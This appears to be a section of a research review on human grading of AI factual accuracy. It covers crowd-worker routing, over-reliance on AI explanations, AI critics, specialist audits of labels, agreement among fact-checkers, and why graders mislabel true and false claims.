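For the second wave, the team split the workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. One of these groups saw a "debate", in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Every group with AI help also saw warnings that the AI could be wrong.

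Workers can misuse such help by trusting it too much or too little. Over-reliance means following the AI's mistakes, so that workers do worse than they would have done alone. Under-reliance means staying wrong when the AI is right. To tell them apart, the team scored workers separately on sentences where the AI's verdict was right and where it was wrong. These are the results for individual workers on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

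| What workers saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Workers who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score did not prevent this, and a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made workers more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. A verdict alone did no statistically significant harm. Only the combination of search results and evidence helped when the AI was right without detectable harm when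 it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit from evidence. The drop had a p-value below 0.001, so chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and the usual strict correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.006. The finding that evidence did no harm is also uncertain. Judging by the standard errors for similar comparisons, the margin on the 2.5-point difference is about 8 points either way, so evidence could have done moderate harm without the study detecting it.

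In a further test, doubling the hourly pay of workers who got at least 80% of their sentences right did not solve the problem. Unaided workers did somewhat better on sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4%), but their overall accuracy barely changed. Workers who saw the reasoning and verdicts followed the AI's mistakes as before.

Debate may deserve a better test, because the model had no training in arguing both sides and workers had to read twice as much text as in any other group. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges did correct their verdicts through AI debate, in an experiment designed to exclude judges who already knew the answers.

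### Practice and the 91.3% figure

Jain and colleagues got their best result by sending the low-confidence sentences to workers who saw search results and evidence. They repeated that condition with 264 workers to collect enough labels for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The evidence may not account for the full two-point rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first wave, while the repeat was open to workers from the earlier waves, so the two groups differed in how much practice they had as well as in the help they received.

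A third wave drew on the same pool of workers, now more practised, and included both aided and unaided groups. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. With practised workers in both groups, routing to unaided workers gave 90.3% by majority vote, and routing to workers with evidence gave 90.5%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individuals who saw the AI's full output (its evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence) now did worse than those who saw nothing, scoring 70.0% compared with 74.1%.

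Learning may not explain all of the improvement, since weaker workers may have dropped out and workers may have taken more care. The first wave graded about 25 sentences an hour and the third about 13, though most third-wave groups had help to read, and every kind of help slowed workers down. Whatever the cause, help that benefits newcomers may not benefit the same people a few weeks later, so an organiser should keep running an unaided group for comparison.

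### How far these accuracy figures can be trusted

Jain and colleagues checked some of the gold labels and found them very accurate, but they give no error rate. If 3% were wrong, that would be 58 sentences, nearly twice the net number that routing corrected. Evenly spread errors would have little effect on the comparison, but an even spread is unlikely because the sentences on which the AI's runs disagree are probably also the hardest for trained raters. The AI had learned from trained raters' detailed examples, while the crowd workers had only a short tutorial, so some of the workers' "errors" may reflect a different idea of what counts as accurate.

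The rule that counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong put the workers at a further disadvantage, since a guess would have been right some of the time. The AI gave only "Accurate" or "Inaccurate" on these sentences, so the rule did not lower its score.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the first-wave majority vote, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. If the higher figure is correct, the crowd trailed the AI by three points instead of seven. The majority vote would then have improved only slightly with practice, reaching 85.8% in the third wave, even though individual workers improved by nearly eight points.

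### Explanations or source passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already shown the danger of persuasive explanations. The study gave 80 Prolific workers claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers, half of which were true. Workers saw the claim alone or with one of four aids: ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, ChatGPT arguments for both sides, or the passages plus an explanation.

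Workers with no help were right 59% of the time, which is close to guessing, since they had nothing to consult. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%. Explanations were also much quicker, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half. On those averages, an organiser would choose explanations. But ChatGPT's verdict alone was right on 78% of the claims, so workers who read its explanations did slightly worse than the software they were checking. Separating the claims by whether ChatGPT was right shows why:

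| What workers saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Showing workers the passages along with the explanation recovered only part of the loss. Showing them arguments for both sides removed the over-reliance but also most of the benefit when ChatGPT was right, much as the debate did at Google DeepMind. Workers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Current models write more coherently than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so this warning sign is probably rarer in their output.

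A newer experiment makes it possible to separate false alarms from misses. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 Prolific workers to check AI answers about three science articles. The team made 30% of the answers wrong. Workers saw the full article, three retrieved passages or an AI explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the share of answers that workers accepted did, at 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% respectively. The two error rates below follow from those acceptance rates and the reported accuracy:

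| What workers saw | Accuracy | Misses (share of wrong answers accepted) | False alarms (share of right answers rejected) | Time per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 26% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 19% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 60% | 2% | 25 seconds |

Youden's J is about 0.65 for both the full article and the passages, and 0.39 for explanations. The passages saved time without making workers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they made workers more suspicious. Irons and colleagues suggest that workers may have rejected answers when three passages weren't enough to confirm them.

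That suspicion would lead workers to flag many true claims if the model were accurate. If 5% of a model's claims were false and the error rates stayed the same, workers with passages would flag about 19% of its claims. Workers with explanations would flag about 4%, which is closer to the true rate, but they would miss 60% of the false claims. The prompt told the explaining model to justify each answer, right or wrong, so a model asked for a neutral assessment might mislead people less.

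In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no such effect. Their 208 Prolific workers saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with one click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Workers who also saw an explanation of the verdict chose to use the AI's wrong verdicts 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 36% for those who saw neither. The differences were not significant.

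Easy access to the evidence is a plausible reason, since 64% of the workers opened both documents for every claim. But explanations still discouraged reading, as 55–57% of workers who had one opened everything, compared with 83% of those who didn't. The task was also more forgiving than ordinary grading, because the alternative to using the AI's verdict was "do more research", which didn't commit a doubtful worker to an answer. Everyone saw a verdict, so the experiment tests only the effect of adding an explanation and doesn't contradict the finding that evidence without a verdict is safer.

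### AI critics

Graders can also get help from an AI critic that looks for errors and describes them. OpenAI tested this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on programs written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs, so they knew which errors there were to find. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

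The team then let reviewers start from CriticGPT's comments. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than reviewers produced alone. Reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly removed false alarms, while CriticGPT found most of the errors.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

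This suggests that raters had approved many faulty answers, but the two percentages don't fairly measure how much critiques help. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The second readers also saw the critique, and without independent gold labels, there is no way to tell how often it led them to report a problem that wasn't there.

### Routing with newer models

Rishub Jain, who worked on the DeepMind study, led two follow-up projects that tested routing with newer models and found almost no gain. People in both projects mostly answered questions or judged AI behaviour, so the results are only indirect evidence about grading claims.

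In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 Prolific workers with GPT-5-mini. On FACTS Search, a set of questions that require web research, the workers' majority answer was right 69.4% of the time and the model's 86.7%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the figures were 81.7% and 98.3%. The team left SimpleQA out of the routing test because the model made so few errors for people to correct.

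This time the researchers chose the routing thresholds on separate data. Across the remaining tasks, routing reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Routing helped little because unaided people were less accurate than the model on the questions where the model was least confident (28.4% versus 37.7%). Sending all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

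Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 workers on eight datasets, two of them factual. The majority answer of three unaided workers was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. These scores are close partly because the team picked tasks that AI models found difficult. The workers' majority answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would score 78.0%. The routing methods, which chose between the human and AI answers, could not identify those items. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best method for each scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

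With AI help, workers' mistakes were more like the AI's. Some workers saw Sonnet's top three answers in random order, each with a short reason. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the workers' majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On FACTS questions, overall accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the same help. The assistant answered those questions from memory, without a search engine, so this result applies more to help without sources than to help in general. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups could account for part of the change.

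An organiser should run a pilot before paying to route low-confidence claims to crowd workers, because the 10.8-point advantage at Google DeepMind was measured with particular workers and a model that is now several generations old. A few hundred carefully labelled low-confidence claims will show whether the available workers beat the current AI on them.

### Workers who bring their own AI

Routing also assumes that people and the AI make different mistakes, which stops being true if workers quietly ask a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes running the same five-minute survey on two platforms, with about 50 people on each. The researchers' detection methods flagged 8% of Prolific participants for using language models and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Although the task was a survey rather than grading, the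 result suggests that the choice of platform can determine whether an "unaided" group really worked without AI.

Workers' use of language models will be harder to detect in factuality grading than in writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from crowd workers, and 44 of them had seen workers use language models. The most common clue was an AI-like writing style, mentioned by 63.6% of the 44. A grader who only clicks "Accurate" or "Inaccurate" leaves no writing to inspect. Hidden test questions with known answers won't reliably catch these workers either, because a worker who copies verdicts from a good chatbot will pass most of them.

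## Specialists and professional fact-checkers as graders

Specialists and professional fact-checkers can miss errors and disagree with one another, though many projects treat their labels as the truth because they know more than crowd workers and spend longer on each claim. PhD-level specialists missed at least a quarter of the errors that researchers had planted in reports on the specialists' own subjects. Three professional fact-checkers who researched the same news articles reached a unanimous verdict on only half of them. Specialists did much better after an AI system challenged their labels. They missed fewer errors, but the test contained too few true claims to show whether they also rejected fewer of those.

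### Specialists grading reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues, whose specialists labelled 60.8% of hidden items correctly, designed their study to favour the specialists. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, each with a peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would grade. Each student wrote six research questions in that area. Three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, answered them. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies only five students.

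After trial runs, the team concluded that graders need very narrow expertise. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes when grading a report about retrieval, a neighbouring topic. Professors often paid less attention to fine details than students did. A second grader with a slightly different background tended to defer to the first, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

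A single report can contain hundreds of claims, so the team sampled about 40 sentences from each, favouring those central to the argument or flagged by an automatic checker. Graders marked each sentence "Supported", "Inconclusive" or "Contradictory", and one faulty part was enough to fail the whole sentence. For example, one sentence correctly described how researchers test an AI system, but it listed Natural Questions among the "multi-hop" question sets, which require combining several facts, when Natural Questions mostly requires only one. The grader marked the sentence "Contradictory", but the team's automatic checker had passed it.

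The planted errors were just as small. In a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, the team swapped the names of two papers, crediting each with the other's finding. In another, they changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. In a third, they turned one of the factors behind students' listening scores into the "primary factor". The altered sentences are as plausible as the originals, so a grader can't catch the errors from general knowledge of the field and has to check the cited paper.

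The specialists reported high confidence in their labels. Because most of the hidden items were planted errors, their 60.8% score mostly reflects how many errors they missed. That share was between 28%, if they rejected every true item, and 47%, if they accepted every true item. Their false-alarm rate, the share of true items they rejected, could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Their score can't be compared with the 75.1% that crowd workers scored at Google DeepMind, because those workers had the much easier task of grading sentences from everyday chatbot answers.

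### Letting an AI system challenge the labels

Huang and colleagues concluded that specialists should spend less time labelling from scratch and more time judging disputes. Their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, has five steps:

1. Specialists label the claims and give a reason for each label. This makes the first version of the dataset.
2. An AI system, the challenger, grades the same claims. Wherever its verdict differs from the recorded label, it submits its own verdict with a reason and evidence.
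3. An auditor compares the two reasons and accepts the challenge only if the challenger's has better evidence or reasoning.
4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the dataset, together with the reasons for them.
5. Only then does the team score the challenger, using the new version.

Scoring comes last so that a model doesn't lose a point for being right about a mislabelled claim.

The specialists who had written the first labels acted as auditors for three rounds and faced a stronger challenger in each. They didn't know how good it was, and the team told them that both its verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes. Their accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to 85.3% and finally to 90.9%. Huang and colleagues break down who corrected whom. Their percentages add up to the first round's result, and they correspond to these numbers of items:

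| Specialist's first label | AI verdict | Label after the audit | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The AI system corrected the specialists eight times as often as it misled them. The system alone was right on 104 items (72.7%), so the audited labels were more accurate than either the specialists' own labels or the system's. The specialists' accuracy rose from 62% to 92% where the system was right and fell from 59% to 49% where it was wrong. Crowd workers at Google DeepMind who saw an AI's reasoning and verdicts had lost about as much accuracy when the AI was wrong as they gained when it was right. The specialists knew their subjects, but they had also researched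 each claim and committed to a label before they saw the AI's verdict, steps that an organiser could ask any grader to take.

The rise to 90.9% needs two qualifications. Huang and colleagues report no comparison group that reconsidered its labels without AI help, so a second look may account for some of the gain. The hidden items also reward suspicion. A grader who marked every one of them "unsupported" would score 83.9%, which is more than the specialists managed after the first audit. The overall scores allow these ranges for the two kinds of error:

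| Stage | Hidden items right | Planted errors missed | True items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 60.8% | 28–47% | 0–100% |
| After the first audit | 80.4% | 4–23% | 0–100% |
| After the second audit | 85.3% | 0–18% | 0–91% |
| After the third audit | 90.9% | 0–11% | 0–57% |

The specialists' misses fell from at least 28% to at most 11%. Their false alarms may have fallen too, but the same totals also fit a rise.

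### What the audits cost and whom they favour

Building the whole dataset of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, including the hours of the team's own graders. On the test set, the first labelling covered 621 claims and used 65.5% of the expert time. The three audits covered 361, 247 and 182 disputed claims and used 21.1%, 7.7% and 5.7% of the time. A disputed claim therefore took a little over half as long as a new one in the first audit, and about 30% as long in the next two. Together, the audits took roughly half as much expert time as the first labelling.

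An organiser with less money could audit only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues used their records to estimate how accuracy would have changed if the specialists had judged only a random share of the disputes in each round. After three rounds, it would have reached 89.5% with three-quarters of the disputes judged and 85.3% with half. The team also tried accepting a change only when an AI auditor agreed with the human one, which helped slightly in the second round and hurt slightly in the third.

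Under this procedure, the labels could drift toward the challengers' habits, because only claims that a challenger disputes come up for revision, and the challenger also chooses the evidence. If every challenger searches the same websites or finds the same kind of argument convincing, the dataset will gradually reflect that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose to keep testing the labels on hidden items and to call the experts back whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. These safeguards will matter more if AI agents take over most of the auditing, as the team plans. But the hidden items include only 23 true claims, so they would be slow to reveal a drift toward rejecting true claims.

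The drift could already affect the paper's own comparison of automatic checkers. The challengers in the second and third rounds were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's checker. On the labels it had helped to revise, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% and the best rival 69.1%. Most rivals were never used to challenge a label, because the team decided to hold new audits only for a checker that beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden items, and none did. If DeepFact-Eval led a specialist to accept a wrong label, a rival that got the claim right was marked wrong. The hidden items give the ranking some separate support, but the 14-point gap may overstate DeepFact-Eval's lead.

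### Whether professional fact-checkers agree with one another

The main studies of professional fact-checkers compare their verdicts with one another, so they measure agreement, not accuracy. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers claims in political advertisements. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) matched claims checked by Snopes, which investigates rumours, with those checked by PolitiFact, which mostly rates statements by politicians. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) checked whether statements that Donald Trump made as president, and that PolitiFact rated, also appeared in *The Washington Post*'s database of his false and misleading claims. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) instead recruited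 three professional fact-checkers, who each researched the same 207 news articles.

| Study | Items compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute | 150 claims from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns | 95–100%, depending on the organisations |
| Lee, Xiong and colleagues | 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact | Same rating for 69.6%, one outright contradiction |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 109 Trump statements rated on both scales | Correlation of 0.45 between ratings, almost no dispute about falsehood |
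| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles, three fact-checkers each | All three gave the same label to 49.3% |

Much of the difference depends on what the researchers counted as a disagreement. Lee, Xiong and colleagues found 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by hand. In 98 cases, Snopes had used a rating with no PolitiFact equivalent, such as "Miscaptioned". In 59, the two sites had focused on different parts of the claim. For example, both found that members of the US Congress had not voted themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" over "False" because members' office budgets had gone up. Another 57 pairs turned out to involve different claims. In 13, Snopes had rated the claim "Unproven" and PolitiFact had rated it "False".

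The one remaining contradiction concerned Ben Carson, a Republican politician, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. The sites disagreed about whether this meant he had said it about illegal immigrants, so the case is more an ambiguity than an error by either side. Snopes and PolitiFact therefore almost never contradict each other about the facts. But even without the 57 mismatched pairs, they gave different labels to a quarter of the claims, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who uses their ratings as gold labels.

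Fact-checkers disagree most about statements in the middle of the scale. Markowitz and colleagues found near-perfect agreement on the statements that PolitiFact rated worst, "Pants on Fire", but those it rated "Half True" received two, three or four "Pinocchios" from the *Post* almost at random. Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios, the worst rating, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land. Chloe Lim compared 1,178 PolitiFact articles with 325 from the *Post*, according to Lee, Xiong and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* (2023). Lim found that the two organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods by candidates in the 2016 election, but much less often on their ambiguous statements.

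The choice of claims also makes agreement look high. Fact-checkers look for statements that seem wrong, and according to *Fact-check?* (2026), 39 organisations rated only 8% of 115,952 claims true. PolitiFact rated 11% of its claims true or mostly true, and Snopes 29%. If both had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed about 67% of the time on whether a claim was true or mostly true.

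Some of the agreement in the study of Trump's statements came from how the statements were selected. The *Post*'s database contains only statements it judged false or misleading, and the main comparison used only those PolitiFact rated half true or worse. Markowitz and colleagues also looked for 64 statements PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and found only one in the database. This suggests that the two fact-checkers agree, but the *Post* may never have checked the other 63. Its database also lacked 23% of the statements PolitiFact had rated half true or worse.

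Published verdicts aren't independent either. When PolitiFact rejected a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, it cited Snopes's article from three days earlier. Within an organisation, several people usually contribute to a rating. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described peer review and collective decisions on verdicts, and one of them valued these practices as a protection against bias.

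The experiment by Allen and colleagues is the best guide to what an organiser gets by hiring individual fact-checkers. Three fact-checkers labelled the same articles as true, misleading or false, or said that they couldn't tell. Exactly two of them agreed on 42.0% of the articles, each gave a different label on 8.7%, and all three agreed on the rest. Two fact-checkers picked at random would have agreed 63% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38. If every article has one correct label, the fact-checkers were wrong on at least 20% of the articles on average. Some of the disagreement comes from the rating scale, because "misleading" and "false" overlap. The articles were also harder than average, since Facebook's software had picked many of them as likely to be false or misleading.

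In a study by Allen and colleagues, crowds of untrained people did surprisingly well, though not quite as well as a professional fact-checker would have. The three fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The average rating of 22 crowd workers, who saw only the headline, the opening lines and the name of the publisher, had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because an average is less noisy than one person's rating and so easier to match. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with their average.

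### Scoring models against fact-checkers' ratings

Researchers often use PolitiFact's ratings as an answer key. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna that gave 15 language models more than 6,000 claims and asked them to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim. Models that relied on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones.

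A model can score low on this test and still be able to tell true claims from false ones. PolitiFact uses "Pants on Fire" for a claim that is both false and ridiculous, so a model that calls such a claim "False" has the facts right but loses the point. Snopes would lose points too. On the matched claims, it gave the same rating as PolitiFact 70–75% of the time, even though Lee, Xiong and colleagues had merged "False" with "Pants on Fire". Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, defended ratings to Poynter (2017) as a service to readers who want to know how accurate a statement is relative to others. A scale can serve those readers well without being precise enough to use as an answer key.

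The models in DeVerna's study did far better when the researchers gave them relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The best scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information. But a summary of the article behind a rating makes that rating unusually easy to predict. The result is encouraging for tools that find existing fact-checks, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

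Anyone who wants to use published ratings can recode them first. *VeriTaS* (2026) notes that labels such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios" often mix several qualities. It rates 36,000 claims separately on whether the claim is true, whether it leaves out crucial context, and whether an attached image is authentic and correctly described. Each score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for complete uncertainty. This distinguishes technically true but misleading statements from half-wrong ones, which could otherwise get the same label.

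Fact-checkers seldom publish true claims, and recoding their verdicts can't supply the missing ones. A checker tested on those verdicts could look accurate by rejecting nearly everything, as a grader could on the hidden items in *DeepFact*. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, is an exception, with 73.7% of its verdicts rated "true". To measure false alarms, an organiser will usually have to add true claims from another source.

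### Journalists grading AI news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest exercise in which journalists graded AI answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages (EBU, 2025). They asked whether each answer was accurate, whether its sources supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own and whether it gave enough context. According to DW, Germany's international broadcaster, a BBC study earlier that year had used the same method.

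The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The trade site Journalism.co.uk reported this under the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, but the 45% includes answers whose only fault was poor sourcing or missing context. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, the only category that corresponds to what this report calls a false claim, affected 20%.

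The report by the EBU and BBC has an appendix on the journalists' reviews and quality assurance, but correcting the 45% would require a more specific figure, the rate at which journalists flagged sound answers. Even a low rate per criterion adds up when an answer can fail on any of five. If journalists wrongly flagged each criterion on 5% of sound answers, independently of the others, they would find a problem in 23% of sound answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then put the true share of faulty answers at about 29%, assuming that the journalists caught every real fault. With a rate of 1% per criterion, that share would be about 42%.

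The graders' employers also had an interest in the outcome. Assistants draw on the broadcasters' reporting, and the EBU and BBC used the findings to call for stronger enforcement of laws on information integrity. This is a good reason to have outsiders regrade a random sample without knowing the first verdict, though it isn't evidence that anyone graded unfairly.

In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), Forum AI, which builds expert-led tests of AI systems, had specialists with fact-checking experience judge about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. At least two people graded each claim, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic related to kappa, was only 0.39. Experts in the same project agreed more about whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72).

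The team had made about a fifth of the test claims false. If graders also marked about a fifth of them false, an alpha of 0.39 means two graders disagreed on roughly 20% of the claims. One grader must have been wrong in each disagreement, so the average grader got at least 10% wrong by the project's standard. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly people applied that standard. One example was a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Graders who had read the same evidence could differ on whether it covered most states.

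The grading standard favours missing a false claim over rejecting a true one. Graders could mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and had to mark ambiguous claims true. Senior fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these, the reviewers found that the AI judge was right or that the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The 60% is not the experts' error rate, because it includes ambiguous claims that they were required to mark true, and because the review covered only disagreements.

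The test claims also seem to have been much harder to judge than ordinary ones. The published averages imply that the AI judge rejected about 27% of the true claims in the test. But when Wilde and colleagues ran it on all the answers from four chatbots, it marked only 0.9–4.3% of the claims false, depending on the chatbot, which would be impossible if it rejected 27% of ordinary true claims. Perhaps the team looked for false test claims among those that software had flagged, which would bring in many borderline cases. Whatever the reason, the error rates from this test are unsuitable for correcting the chatbots' scores, and experts probably agree more often on ordinary claims than an alpha of 0.39 suggests.

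### Medical experts

Experts can disagree about medical claims even though there is a large research literature to consult. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked the same five medical claims against the same abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. Their agreement stayed low even after several rounds in which they helped improve the instructions.

In 20 of the 25 judgments, the expert found no relevant abstract and so gave no verdict on the claim. All five experts agreed on this for three of the claims. On the other two, half of the ten judgments were "No Relevant Abstracts", so the experts disagreed about whether there was any evidence to weigh, before considering what it meant. Five claims are too few to estimate how often medical experts disagree in general. But the result is a reason to be wary of forcing a verdict of true or false, because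 a two-way label would have hidden these experts' most common answer.

### The case for AI-first checking

Mike Caulfield, who has spent years teaching people how to verify what they see online, thinks professionals should no longer do the first check. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes running an AI agent overnight on 82 photographs from the social network X. He had built the agent over about a month and adjusted it on a couple of hundred examples. He judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do." He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process.

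His examples are impressive. One photograph supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox version came out in 2005. It also found an interview suggesting that the two met only around 2009. For a picture of the actor John Cena in a red dress, it found the original photograph from a film set and listed the details that matched.

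These examples show that the agent can find evidence most people would overlook, but they don't show how often it is wrong. Caulfield gives no error rate and no results from human fact-checkers on the same photographs, and he reviewed the agent's work himself. He also writes that humans still need to validate the output, which makes them auditors, the role in which specialists did their best work in *DeepFact*. The *DeepFact* results lend his argument some support, since even the weakest challenger did better than the specialists on the hidden items. That challenger ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models available to Caulfield.

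Before Caulfield wrote, a fact-checker from Poland interviewed for *Show Me the Work* had doubted that anyone could reliably code something as complex as truth into a machine. The low agreement among professionals partly supports that objection for half-truths and loaded wording, but the objection is much weaker for the date of a video game or the origin of a photograph. Caulfield could test his claim on such questions directly by mixing photographs with known histories, including many authentic ones, into the next batch and giving the same batch to experienced fact-checkers.

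## Why graders mark true claims false and false claims true

Graders tend to reject true claims when the evidence is hard to find or the claim seems odd, and to accept false claims that don't seem odd enough to check. Experiments support some specific causes, such as confident wording and deference to an AI system's verdict, while others are plausible but have less direct evidence. Knowing the cause helps an organiser choose a remedy, because hiring more graders cancels out some kinds of mistake but reinforces others.

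### Why true claims look false

Some graders assume a claim is false if they can't find evidence for it. Suppose a chatbot says that a village school burned down in 1893, and the only record is in a local newspaper that nobody has digitised. A grader who searches the web for ten minutes will find nothing and may mark the claim false.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a claim is false when searches usually find support for true claims on that subject. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's claims are true, and graders never find support for the false ones. For obscure local history, they might find support for 60% of the true claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 380 true ones and 50 false ones would then lack support, so 88% of the unsupported claims would be true. For well-documented subjects, graders might find support for 98% of the true claims. That would leave 19 true claims and the same 50 false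 ones unsupported, so only 28% of the unsupported claims would be true. After a failed search, it is therefore reasonable to guess that a claim about a capital city is false, but not a claim about a village school.

Chatbot users can make the same mistake in public, for example by accusing a chatbot of inventing a book that exists but is out of print. Such cases are hard to count, because someone who never finds the book has no reason to publish a correction.

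Outdated knowledge can lead a grader to mark a true claim false without searching. A grader who learned at school that a metal cylinder in France defines the kilogram may reject the claim that a constant of nature defines it, which has been true since 2019. A reference date would not help a grader who feels no need to look anything up. Graders may also reject a true claim because it surprises them. The claim that Nintendo dates from 1889 sounds wrong to someone who knows the company only for video games, but the company began by making playing cards. In both cases, the simplest safeguard is to make graders search before they can choose "false".

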